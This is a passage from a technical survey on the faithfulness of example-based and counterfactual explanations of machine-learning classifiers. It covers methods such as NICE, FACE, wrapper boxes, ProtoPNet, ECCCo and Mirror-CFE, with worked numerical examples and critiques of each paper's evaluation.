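Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, each with five concepts per class. On object classification, ICE's explanations reproduced the top label for 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.63. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, reproduced the top label for 99.2% of images with an error of 0.20. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the model.

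That verdict may be too harsh on methods whose importance scores are meant only as a ranking. Suppose a model gives two classes scores of 2 and 0, and an explanation predicts 1 and 0 because its importance scores are half as large as they should be. The ranking of the concepts is perfect, but the probability of the top class falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so the SURF error is 0.15. Readers need the right scale only if they want to know how the concepts add up to the output, not just which concept matters most. SURF also works only at the final layer, where the rest of the model's computation is linear.

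Three of the seven methods, including ICE, make their totals add up to the output by including a residual that has no interpretation, and they leave it out of the explanation that users see. A reader who sees five concepts and a claim that the explanation is complete therefore cannot tell how much of the output those concepts account for. SimplEx at least reports the size of what its examples fail to reproduce.

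## Can real training examples replace synthetic ones?

Most of the errors so far come from synthetic inputs, so an obvious remedy is to use real training examples instead. To explain why a model labelled a picture "dog", one can show the most similar training picture that the model labels "cat". Researchers call this picture the nearest unlike neighbour.

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, define it for tables of data. If the model gives the input $x_0$ the label $\hat y_0$, the neighbour is the closest training example $x_n$ for which

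$$\hat y_n \neq \hat y_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat y_n = y_n,$$

where $y_n$ is the example's recorded label. The model must therefore give the example a different label, and that label must be correct.

A search for a real training example with a different label will succeed as long as the model classifies at least one such example correctly. The result is valid, plausible in the sense that it really occurred, and grounded, because it can be traced to a file name. It also meets Laugel and colleagues' requirement for a path back to the data, because it is already part of the data. Brughmans and colleagues add that a real example is more likely than a synthetic one to keep its label under a different model trained on the same data.

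This list does not include faithfulness. The search uses the model only to label the training examples, so two models that label them identically always get the same explanation. This is an advantage with the circle models *f* and *g*, because the bump in *g* affects no real input and so stays out of the explanation. But it is a serious limitation with the ear and muzzle classifiers, because for any given dog the search returns the same cat for all three.

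Requiring a correct label can also hide a model's faults. Suppose a model mistakes huskies for wolves, and someone asks why it didn't label a certain dog "wolf". The nearest picture that the model labels "wolf" may be of a husky, which would expose the mistake, but the requirement excludes that picture, so the explanation uses one of a real wolf instead. The What-If Tool, an interactive program that Brughmans and colleagues use for comparison, also searches misclassified examples, which seems better for finding faults.

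### Editing the neighbour

A real neighbour usually differs from the input in many features, and the viewer can't tell which matter. NICE therefore has versions that start from the input and copy the neighbour's values into it one feature at a time. At each step they try every remaining feature and keep the best change, such as the one that moves the score most. They stop when the label changes. In the worst case they copy every differing feature and return the neighbour itself, so they always find an answer.

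In this example, the typical dog is at (0, 0) and its neighbour is the typical cat at (1, 1). Copying the cat's ears is enough to change the answer of the classifier that uses only ears, which gives the edited example (1, 0). For the muzzle classifier, copying the muzzle gives (0, 1). The averaging classifier needs both changes, because one change gives a score of 0.5, which is not above its threshold. Unlike the real neighbour, the edited examples distinguish the three classifiers, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) are animals that don't exist. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They measure plausibility by how badly an autoencoder trained on the data reconstructs an example, and they expect a larger error for most hybrids than for either of the real examples.

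Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, do something similar for series of measurements such as heartbeats. Their method, Native Guide, works like this:

1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour of the series, the "native guide".
2. Use an attribution method to find the stretch of the neighbour that matters most to the classifier.
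3. Copy that stretch into the same position in the original series.
4. If the label doesn't change, lengthen the stretch and try again.

A cardiologist could then see a patient's normal heartbeat with one section replaced by a section from a real heart attack. Copying a continuous stretch makes sense because neighbouring measurements depend on each other, but the stretch also has to fit what comes before and after it. In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of such methods, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) point out that a change at one moment may require changes at others to keep the pattern realistic.

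On five small datasets, Native Guide's counterfactuals were significantly closer to the original series than the unedited neighbours were. Delaney and colleagues then used four tests for unusual data to check whether the counterfactuals still looked real. Native Guide mostly did better than the method of Wachter and colleagues, which tended to produce erratic spikes. On the heartbeat data, one test flagged 16% of Native Guide's series and 50% of Wachter's. But the tests gave very different results. On a simulated dataset, one flagged none of Native Guide's series and another flagged half. Delaney and colleagues report no rates for untouched real series, so it is hard to say how many of these flags the editing caused.

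### A path made of real examples

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, want every stop on the way to a counterfactual to be real. They have practical advice in mind, such as telling a rejected borrower how to get a loan, and they object that the nearest counterfactual may be a kind of person who hardly exists. FACE treats each training example as a point in a network and links the points that are close together. It then finds the cheapest route from the input to an example that the model confidently gives the desired label and that lies in a well-populated region. In one version, the cost of a step from $x_i$ to $x_j$ is

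$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right)\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,$$

where $\hat p$ is an estimate of how densely the data fill a region, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A step of length 1 through a nearly empty region with $\hat p = 0.01$ costs about 4.6. Six steps of the same length through a region with $\hat p = 0.5$ cost about 4.2 altogether, so FACE takes the longer way round.

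The formula evaluates the density at an interpolated example halfway between two real ones. Nobody sees this point, but its density helps determine the route. Later variants check more such points. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) samples the density at several places along each line, and *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the negative log-likelihood along the whole path.

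The route has a larger weakness as an explanation of a model. The classifier determines which examples can be the destination, but it doesn't affect how the steps are scored. Two classifiers that accept the same destinations therefore give the same route, even if they use different features. Poyiadzi and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that passes through other zeros before it reaches an 8. The strip looks like a morph and every picture in it is real, but its smoothness comes from the dataset and the choice of steps.

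The route may not be good advice either. Each point on it is a different person, so it doesn't show that anyone moved from one point to the next, for example by becoming slightly richer. Users can forbid steps they know to be impossible, such as a change of sex, and Poyiadzi and colleagues call this kind of knowledge essential.

### Weighting the training examples

A neighbour shows an alternative to the prediction. One can also ask which training examples produced the prediction itself. An example attribution gives each training example a weight $\alpha_i$ so that the weighted labels add up to the prediction:

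$$\hat y = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i$$

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, get the weights from a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the *k* training examples closest to it. They run the training images through a network, take the latent vectors from one layer, and compare the new image with those. With *k* = 10, each neighbour has a weight of 0.1 and every other training image has a weight of 0. If seven of the neighbours are cats, the total for "cat" is 0.7. (SimplEx also writes an input as a weighted mixture of real examples, but it mixes their latent vectors rather than their labels.)

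The sum describes the neighbour classifier exactly, but the network reached its answer in a different way. All of the training images, including those with a weight of 0, helped to shape the network's latent vectors. The weights also depend on which layer the researcher chooses. For one photograph of a car, early layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures, middle layers retrieved cars with similar fronts, and deep layers retrieved some vehicles that looked quite different. On small colour photographs, the neighbour classifier matched the network's accuracy with layers 16 and 19 but did much worse with layer 15. High accuracy is a reason to prefer a layer, but it doesn't show that the layer's neighbours explain the network.

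### Wrapper boxes: replacing the model

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, avoid this gap by using the simpler classifier to make the predictions. They train a language model as usual, remove its final classifier, and fit a "wrapper" to the latent vectors from the layer before it. They tried three wrappers:

- The nearest-neighbour wrapper takes a vote among the closest training examples.
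- The decision tree sorts an input into a group by a series of yes-or-no tests, and then takes a vote among the training examples in that group.
- L-means divides the training examples into two or three clusters and gives an input the majority label of the nearest cluster.

Each decision then comes from a known set of training examples, which the system can show to the user. Su and colleagues tested this with three language models on two tasks: detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The original models were 81–83% accurate on the first task and 90–92% on the second. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Recall is the share of toxic statements that a model catches.

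| Wrapper | Accuracy, toxic statements | Accuracy, sentence pairs | Largest fall in recall, toxic statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0 to +0.96 | −0.77 to +0.11 | −5.63 |
| Decision tree | −0.22 to +0.32 | −0.92 to +0.18 | −11.87 |
| L-means | −0.96 to −0.21 | −2.82 to −0.12 | −4.58 |

Wrappers lose little accuracy, but they can miss many more toxic statements. About three quarters of the statements are harmless, so fewer false alarms can offset these misses in overall accuracy. With one language model, the decision tree caught about 62% of toxic statements, compared with 74% for the original, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

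Su and colleagues state that the explanations are faithful to the wrapper and not to the original neural model. Both models start from the same latent vector but use it differently. Suppose the original final layer uses only the first of two latent entries, and the input has the vector (1, 0). Two training examples with the same label have the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 3). The original layer gives the example at (1, 3) the same score as the input. But the example at (3, 0) is closer to the input, at a distance of 2 instead of 3, so a wrapper that uses one neighbour bases its decision on that example. The two models may agree on the label, but the wrapper's example would be a poor guide to how the original model scores the input. An organisation that keeps using the original model and shows the wrapper's examples is again explaining a model with a surrogate.

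If the organisation deploys the wrapper, its examples determine the answer, and removing them can change it. For every test input on both tasks, Su and colleagues found a set of examples whose removal changed the nearest-neighbour wrapper's answer. The median size of this set was 211 for toxic statements and 6,377 for L-means, which is most of the training data. Showing every example that matters to a decision can therefore mean showing far too many, but showing only a few makes the explanation somewhat less faithful. The researchers left the latent vectors unchanged during these removals, although the removed examples had helped to train the language model that produced the vectors.

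### Similar to whom?

Even a wrapper explains only the last stage of a prediction. As with a SimplEx mixture, the viewer still has to work out what the similar inputs have in common.

ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares an image with prototypes, as the network of Li and colleagues does. Its prototypes represent parts of images, and it needs no generator to draw them. Near the end of training, a step called projection moves each prototype to the closest latent vector of any patch in the training images of its class. Each prototype then exactly matches the latent vector of a real patch, so the network can display that patch, such as a bird's head, beside the matching part of a new photograph.

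Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches the network treats as similar also look similar to people. They took photographs of birds that the network labelled correctly and added noise, too faint to see, to move a prototype's best match to another part of the photograph. In one photograph, the network first matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head, but after the change it matched the same prototype more strongly to the bird's stomach. The noise moved the best match for at least one of the top five prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs for one network and 93% for another. Training the networks to resist such noise cut these figures to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

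An attacker has to design that noise, so its effect is weak evidence about ordinary use. A second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is more worrying because it involves no attacker. They saved the training images of half the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when images come from different sources. The compression leaves marks that people barely notice. The networks were 80–82% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45–50% accurate on the original versions. When the researchers replaced a compressed photograph with its original, the similarity to its top prototype could also drop sharply.

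The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks. But a display of two matching birds' heads doesn't show this, and a viewer would naturally conclude that the heads account for the similarity. The explanation therefore misleads even though the patch is real, the link to the training image is exact, and the similarity score is the one that the network used. Adding random compression during training brought accuracy to 75–78% on both versions and made the similarities steadier, but didn't completely remove the problem.

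### One explanation, two predictions

A display of the best-matching prototypes can also be incomplete. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. The network measures how strongly each of five prototypes appears in an image, multiplies these activations by fixed weights, and adds the results.

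| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 scores 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network labels it "royal". Image 2 scores 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network labels it "emperor". If the explanation is the network's strongest prototype for each image, both images get the same explanation, "royal beak, 8", despite their different labels.

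The remedy that Soria and colleagues propose is an abductive latent explanation, which has to be sufficient for the prediction. Write *e* for the encoder, *c* for the predicted label, and *φ* for everything that the explanation asserts about the latent vectors. The explanation is correct if, for every possible input *x*,

$$\phi(e(x)) \ \Rightarrow\ \text{the model gives } x \text{ the label } c.$$

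The simplest way to build a sufficient explanation is to add prototypes one at a time, from the highest activation down. Each list fixes the activations of its prototypes and implies that all the others lie between 0 and the smallest activation listed. After each addition, one checks the worst case the list allows. With only the royal beak listed, at 8, the other four could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case for "royal", the crest is at 0 and the other three are at 8, so "emperor" wins by 96. Adding the emperor neck patch, at 3, limits the remaining three to 3 or less. "Royal" then wins by at least 14, so the explanation is sufficient. The neck patch completes the explanation even though it counts towards "emperor", because its low activation rules out strong evidence for that species.

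Soria and colleagues also use geometry to narrow the possibilities. If an image patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. These explanations list pairs of a prototype and a patch, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with a count of prototypes. The table gives average sizes for some of the datasets.

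| Images | Prototypes, correct / wrong predictions | Pairs, correct / wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 / none sampled | 6.2 / none sampled |
| Small colour photographs | 36.9 / 61.9 | 6.6 / 19.4 |
| Cars | 12.3 / 140.6 | 992 / 31,634 |
| Birds | 217 / 352 | 671 / 98,000 |

For wrongly labelled birds, the explanation had to include every possible pair. Soria and colleagues suggest that an explanation this large could be a warning that the prediction is unreliable. They accept that people arguably can't interpret explanations of this size, and blame the networks rather than their method.

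They conclude that nearly all of the usual displays, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading. The averages don't quite establish this. Correct predictions for cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, but ten may have been enough for many of them. The worst-case test is also very cautious, because it allows any combination of activations within the limits, including some that no photograph could produce. A display of ten prototypes might therefore be sufficient for every real photograph and still fail the test. Whether these impossible combinations should count is part of the old dispute about inputs outside the data distribution, which using real examples has not removed.

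### Sparse data, distant neighbours and privacy

The nearest training example with a different label can be far away. On the circle, if training examples are packed closely together, the nearest one with a different label from *A* is about 0.77 away. If *A* and *B* are the only examples, the nearest one is *B*, which is 1.41 away. The model and its boundary are the same in both cases, so the distance to a real neighbour reflects gaps in the data as well as the model's behaviour.

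This matters most for unusual inputs. If a bank has few elderly customers, the nearest approved applicant to a rejected 80-year-old may be 50, with a different income, job and debt. Comparing the two hardly shows why the bank rejected the 80-year-old. Some methods reject such poor matches, but may then have no neighbour left to show. The method in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025) accepts a neighbour only if the classifier is confident enough about its label, and returns no explanation when none passes. Large datasets can also be a problem. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a software library's version of FACE stores a value for every pair of training examples, which means ten billion values for 100,000 people. The researchers therefore used only a fraction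 of the data, which creates new gaps between examples.

Using real examples can also expose private data, because each example may be a real person's record. The simplest version of Brughmans and colleagues' method returns a complete training record, and the edited versions still copy some of that person's values, even though the paper lists being able to explain a decision without disclosing private data as an advantage of counterfactuals in general. FACE would disclose the records of a whole chain of people. Su and colleagues say that example-based explanations are not possible if the training data are private.

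Nearest unlike neighbours need not come from the training data. A company could run the model on a separate set of records from people who had agreed to their use, and show the closest one with a different label. That example would be as real and valid as one from the training data, but it would no longer trace the explanation to that data. The same substitution would not work for a wrapper, which has to show the examples it used.

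## Can the model itself decide what its synthetic examples look like?

Generators and real training examples both constrain an explanation from outside the model. The constraint could also come from the model being explained. If a classifier has learned some representation of what cats look like, an explanation could show a cat that fits this representation, even if the representation is wrong.

### Faithfulness as agreement with a learned distribution

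Altmeyer and colleagues built ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals) on this principle. They found that validity wasn't enough to choose between three ways of turning a 9 into a 7, so they defined two further criteria. A counterfactual with target label $y^+$ is plausible if it comes from the true distribution of that class, $p(x \mid y^+)$. It is faithful if it comes from $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution that the model with parameters $\theta$ has learned for that class. If a model has learned a distorted version of a 7, its faithful counterfactuals should therefore be distorted too.

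An ordinary classifier doesn't output a distribution over inputs. It computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In 2020, Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out that one can also read the logits as describing inputs. The energy of an input is its negative logit, and inputs with low energy count as likely:

$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y) = -\text{logit}_y(x), \qquad p_\theta(x \mid y) \propto e^{-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y)}$$

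Suppose that ear shape *u* and muzzle length *v* range from 0 to 1, and that the classifier that uses only ears has a logit of 10*u* for "cat" and a constant logit of 5 for "dog". It then classifies an animal as a cat when *u* exceeds 0.5. Its learned cats have an average ear shape of 0.9, but their muzzles are equally likely to have any length. The muzzle classifier's learned cats mostly have cat-like muzzles, but can have any ear shape with equal probability. Because they include some implausible cats, these distributions distinguish the two models, whereas the nearest real cat does not.

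To get examples from a learned distribution, Altmeyer and colleagues use Langevin dynamics. This starts from a random input and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy, plus some random noise $r_j$:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{E}_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon\, r_j$$

With infinitely many, infinitely small steps, the samples would follow $p_\theta$ exactly. The researchers took 500 steps. They defined a counterfactual's unfaithfulness as its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility as its average distance from real training examples of the target class.

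### How ECCCo searches

The search itself needs no samples. ECCCo starts from the input being explained and changes it to minimise

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x'),\, y^+\big) + \lambda_1\,\text{distance}(x', x) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The loss favours the target label, the distance keeps the result close to the original, and the energy term moves it towards inputs that are typical of the target class under the model. The search continues until the gradient is close to zero, because stopping as soon as the label changed would leave the result near the decision boundary, where examples are rarely typical of either class.

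The last term, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, a way of turning a classifier's probabilities into sets of reasonable labels. It works like this:

1. Set aside some labelled examples, and score each one by 1 minus the probability that the model gives its true label.
2. Find a cut-off that most of these scores, say 90%, don't exceed.
3. For a new input, list every label whose score is within the cut-off.

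If the cut-off is 0.7, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An input with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets two labels, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets one. $\Omega$ is a smooth version of the list's size, so minimising it steers the search away from ambiguous inputs. The usual guarantee, that about 90% of lists contain the true label, applies to new inputs from the same source as the examples set aside, but not to inputs constructed by a search.

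A variant, ECCCo+, searches only along the main directions in which the training data vary. This brings back a simple model of the data, though a far less flexible one than a VAE.

### The explanation changes with the model

Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets: three artificial ones with two features, three tabular ones about housing and credit, and two of small images. They compared it with REVISE and the methods of Wachter and of Schut. The models included ordinary networks and joint energy models, which learn to generate examples as well as classify them. Training a joint energy model lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples that the model generates itself.

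The table shows the results for California housing data, where each model was an ensemble of five networks. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Implausibility, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, joint energy models | Implausibility, joint energy models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
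| Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful by this measure and by far the least plausible. For the joint energy models, they were also more plausible than Wachter's. REVISE's images look equally plausible in both cases, so they would not show that one model has learned a much less realistic representation of the data than the other. The best argument for ECCCo is that its images do show this. Accuracy doesn't reveal the difference either, because the ordinary networks were slightly more accurate, at 88% against 86%.

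Removing the conformal penalty raised ECCCo's unfaithfulness for the ordinary networks only from 3.69 to 3.70, while removing the energy term raised it to 4.03, almost the same as Wachter's.

The evidence from images is weaker. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, unfaithfulness ranged only from 0.243 for ECCCo to 0.248 for REVISE. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations of the data, but the digit results don't fit this well. ECCCo's counterfactuals were less plausible for a joint energy model, which had learned to generate digits, than for an ordinary convolutional network, which hadn't (implausibility of 0.46 and 0.39). This may be partly due to the measure, since REVISE had better implausibility scores than ECCCo+ even though the researchers thought ECCCo+ produced much better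 digits.

### Do a classifier's logits describe a distribution?

The definition assumes that logits contain what a model has learned about its inputs. Ordinary training gives little reason to expect this, because it scores a classifier on its probabilities, which softmax computes from the differences between logits. Adding any function *c*(*x*) to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, whether or not *x* resembles the training data. But it multiplies the supposed distribution $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ by $e^{c(x)}$, which can change it completely.

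Suppose that a second ears classifier has 10*v* added to both logits, so the logit for "cat" is 10*u* + 10*v* and the logit for "dog" is 5 + 10*v*. The two classifiers return the same probabilities for every animal, and neither uses the muzzle to tell cats from dogs. If we run ECCCo on the dog at (0, 0), we can measure distance as the sum of the changes and set $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.1$, as the researchers did for most of their tables. For the first classifier, lengthening the muzzle by 1 adds 0.1 to the distance term and lowers no other term, so the search changes only the ears and ends at (1, 0), which is an excellent explanation. For the second, the same change adds 0.1 to the distance term but lowers the energy term by 1, so the search ends at (1, 1) and the viewer sees the muzzle change too.

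The logits are part of the model, so a difference between them is real, but it has no effect on any decision, and most viewers want to know about decisions. The first classifier's logit for "dog" is also a problem because it is the same for every animal, so the classifier's learned "dogs" include typical cats, which it would confidently label "cat".

Even logits that affect decisions may give low energy to inputs far from the data. The circle models *f* and *g* agree on every real input. Suppose each model's score is the logit for *B*'s class. Among inputs on or inside the circle, *f* then has its lowest energy at a real input, (−0.71, 0.71), while *g* has its lowest energy almost at the centre, where the bump peaks and no real input lies. A counterfactual near the centre would therefore count as faithful to *g*, although it would mislead anyone asking about real inputs.

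### A score built on the same energy

ECCCo minimises the model's energy, and the unfaithfulness score measures distance from samples that the researchers obtained by lowering the same energy. The baselines don't use that energy directly, so ECCCo has a built-in advantage. The comparison shows that ECCCo achieves its stated aim, but it can't show that the aim is the right one. (The researchers also tried minimising the distance to the samples directly, and abandoned this because it was slow and gave less plausible results.)

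The samples may not represent the learned distribution well either. Following common practice, the researchers set the step size and the noise separately. Under the Langevin formula, a step size of 2 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.41, but they used 0.01. With so little noise, the procedure mostly moves downhill to the nearest low point of the energy instead of exploring the whole distribution.

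One of their results suggests that this happened. In an artificial dataset called Circles, the real examples of each class form a ring. For an ordinary network, REVISE's valid counterfactuals were on average 0.43 from the real examples of the target class but only 0.01 from the samples. Points can be this close to all of the samples only if the samples are almost in the same place. For the artificial datasets, the researchers also kept only the 25 lowest-energy samples out of 50, which would bring them closer together. Measured by distance from the samples, REVISE was far more faithful than ECCCo, which scored 0.71, although REVISE produced a valid counterfactual less than half of the time.

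Averaging the distances causes another problem. Suppose a model has learned the unit circle perfectly and its samples are spread evenly around it. A genuine sample is on average 1.27 from the others, but the centre is exactly 1 from all of them. The centre therefore scores as more faithful than the model's own samples, even though it is a blend the model would never generate. The implausibility measure has the same flaw.

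### Mirror-CFE: reflecting an image in the decision boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, use the classifier's latent space instead of its logits. Many image classifiers end with a linear layer, so the boundary between two labels is flat in the space just before that layer. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats this boundary as a mirror. Let $z_s$ be the latent vector of the original image, let *w* be the target label's weights minus the original label's, and let *b* be the same difference for the constant terms. The method moves along the line

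$$z(k) = z_s - 2k\,\frac{w \cdot z_s + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\; w, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1.$$

The paper's formula divides by the length of *w* only once, which is correct only if that length is 1. At *k* = 0.5, the vector reaches the nearest point where the two labels tie. At *k* = 1, it reaches the mirror image of $z_s$, where the two labels have swapped probabilities. For example, with $z_s = (3, 1)$, $w = (-2, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the path passes through (1, 2) and ends at (−1, 3), and the difference between the two logits goes from −5 to 0 to 5.

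The classifier therefore determines both the direction and the length of the move, whereas in DiDAE it affects only the length. This makes the latent part of Mirror-CFE unusually faithful, at least to the final layer. However, the path can lead to vectors that no image produces. The paper applies Mirror-CFE to ResNets, image networks whose final latent vectors normally have no negative entries, so no image could produce (−1, 3).

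### The decoder comes back

People can't look at a latent vector, so Mirror-CFE trains a decoder to turn each point on the path into a picture. The classifier stays fixed during this training. Two objectives train the decoder to produce pictures for which the classifier returns the intended probabilities and latent vector. Others train it to reproduce real photographs and, as in a GAN, to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real. Another keeps distances between pictures roughly proportional to distances between latent vectors.

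A classifier's latent vector can omit any detail that the classifier ignores, and the decoder has to fill those details in. If the ears classifier's latent vector contains nothing about muzzles, the decoder might change the muzzle along with the ears, as a separately trained generator might, and the objectives that involve the classifier can't discourage this.

In Chowdhury and colleagues' work, larger pictures lost detail and came out blurry or artificial. They let the decoder take fine detail from the classifier's earlier layers, and added a module that mostly confines the changes to regions associated with either label. On photographs of faces with open or closed mouths, passing the detail through without editing it changed the label only 3% of the time, because the decoder nearly copied the original. Editing the detail without restricting the changes to particular regions changed the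 label 78% of the time, and doing both changed it 94% of the time. The decoder's design therefore strongly affects what a viewer sees, even when the path through latent space is the same.

The main results are for handwritten digits, clothing and blood cells. The researchers tested for adversarial examples by blurring each counterfactual and checking whether it kept its new label. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that had the target label before and after blurring. C3LT, the baseline whose pictures they found most sensible, uses a pretrained generator.

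| Method | Digits, before / after | Clothing, before / after | Blood cells, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 100% / 79% | 100% / 87% | 99% / 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, first picture with the new label | 100% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 99% / 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, mirror image | 100% / 99% | 99% / 96% | 99% / 98% |

The blur test seems to miss many adversarial examples. On both datasets, 99% of the first pictures with the new label passed the test, but when the researchers inspected a few of them, they judged two of the three clothing examples and the blood cell to be adversarial. The changes became visible further along the path.

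The comparison with REVISE also looks unreliable. Chowdhury and colleagues report that REVISE reached the target label for only 2% of digits, whereas Altmeyer and colleagues reported 85–96% on the same dataset with other networks.

To measure faithfulness, Chowdhury and colleagues compared the classifier's probabilities for each decoded picture with the intended ones. The average gap was below 3 percentage points. This suggests that the scores under the strip are accurate, but the decoder was trained to reduce this gap, and the researchers didn't report it for any other method. Pictures made for a classifier that relies only on ears could also pass this check perfectly while showing changes in the muzzle.

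The morphs can still suggest useful hypotheses. In one case, the classifier had mistaken a checked coat for a shirt, and the path towards "coat" removed the checks. The researchers point out that many shirts in the dataset have such patterns, so the classifier may well have relied on them. The decoder may also have learned that coats are usually plain. Removing only the checks from the original picture would help distinguish between these explanations.

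### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

If a model has a poor idea of the data, a faithful explanation will look strange. One response is to improve the model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while a network is still learning and use them to correct it:

1. Pick some training examples, and choose a random target label for each.
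2. Search for a counterfactual with that label, using the network as it currently is.
3. Compare each finished counterfactual with a real example of the target class. Lower the energy of the real example and raise the energy of the counterfactual.
4. Take earlier stages of the search, where no feature has changed by more than a small amount, and train the network to keep their original labels.

Step 3 adds the following term to the usual training loss, with $x^+$ for the real example and $x'$ for the counterfactual:

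$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+ \mid y^+) - \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+)$$

As the counterfactuals become more like real examples, the two parts begin to cancel out. The term also reduces the ambiguity in the logits, because it compares the logit of one label at two different inputs. Adding 10*v* to every logit would change the result, so the term constrains that part of the logits.

The method can also protect features that people can't change, such as age. Training ignores differences in these features between the counterfactual and the real example, so the network has to make its counterfactuals plausible through other features.

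The researchers compared networks trained this way with ordinary ones on nine datasets, seven of which are shown in the table. The first results column uses average distance from real examples. The second uses a measure that is zero only if the counterfactuals and the real examples have the same distribution, so it doesn't favour the centre of a ring. The cost is how far an input must move to get a new label when some features are protected. Negative numbers mean the new training made things worse, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

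| Data | Fall in implausibility, average distance | Fall in implausibility, whole distribution | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles | 59% | 94% | 43% |
| Overlapping clusters | −2% (n.s.) | −28% (n.s.) | 41% |
| Census income | 0% (n.s.) | 34% | 4% (n.s.) |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 44% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | −18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 66% |
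| Handwritten digits | 6% | −70% (n.s.) | −35% |

Plausibility improves for most of the tables, but the comparison is with ordinary training, not joint energy models. The main results also use ECCCo both to train and to test the networks, so they don't show how plausible another method's counterfactuals would be.

The effect on protected features is less consistent. For Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers in financial distress, the distance an input had to move to get a new label fell by 66%, but the network's median sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. For digits, the distance increased, which the researchers attribute to small adversarial changes being enough to alter an ordinary network's label. Those short routes to a new label accurately reflected how the original network behaved, and training removed them.

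Such training can also change which features a model relies on. For the ears classifier, the counterfactual for a typical dog is a dog with a cat's ears. Step 3 gives this hybrid a higher energy than a real cat, which has the same ears but a different muzzle, so the network has to start using the muzzle. The new counterfactual is a complete cat, which may be faithful to the retrained network but would misdescribe the original.

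C-VCE (July 2026) changes the model differently, by building the classifier into a diffusion model through a layer of concepts. This removes the separation between the network that classifies images and the network that generates them, but only for classifiers built this way.

Neither approach explains a model already in use. A bank that wants to know why its current system rejected someone last year can't find out by training a replacement, even one with the same accuracy. As with wrapper boxes, the explanations apply only to decisions the new model makes.

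## How can one test whether an interpolated explanation is faithful?

A test of faithfulness has to be able to give different results for models that work differently. A changed label, a realistic picture and a viewer's approval are easy to get and prove little, because the same picture of a typical cat produces all three for both the ears classifier and the muzzle classifier.

Predicting the model's output isn't enough either. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models whose output is a sum of known parts, so the true contribution of each part follows from the formula. They compared these contributions with the ones they got from five attribution methods. An attribution's contributions also add up to a prediction of the output, and the methods that predicted it best did not always get the contributions right.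 (The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.2 to 1, but each comparison covered only four or five methods, so single values mean little.)

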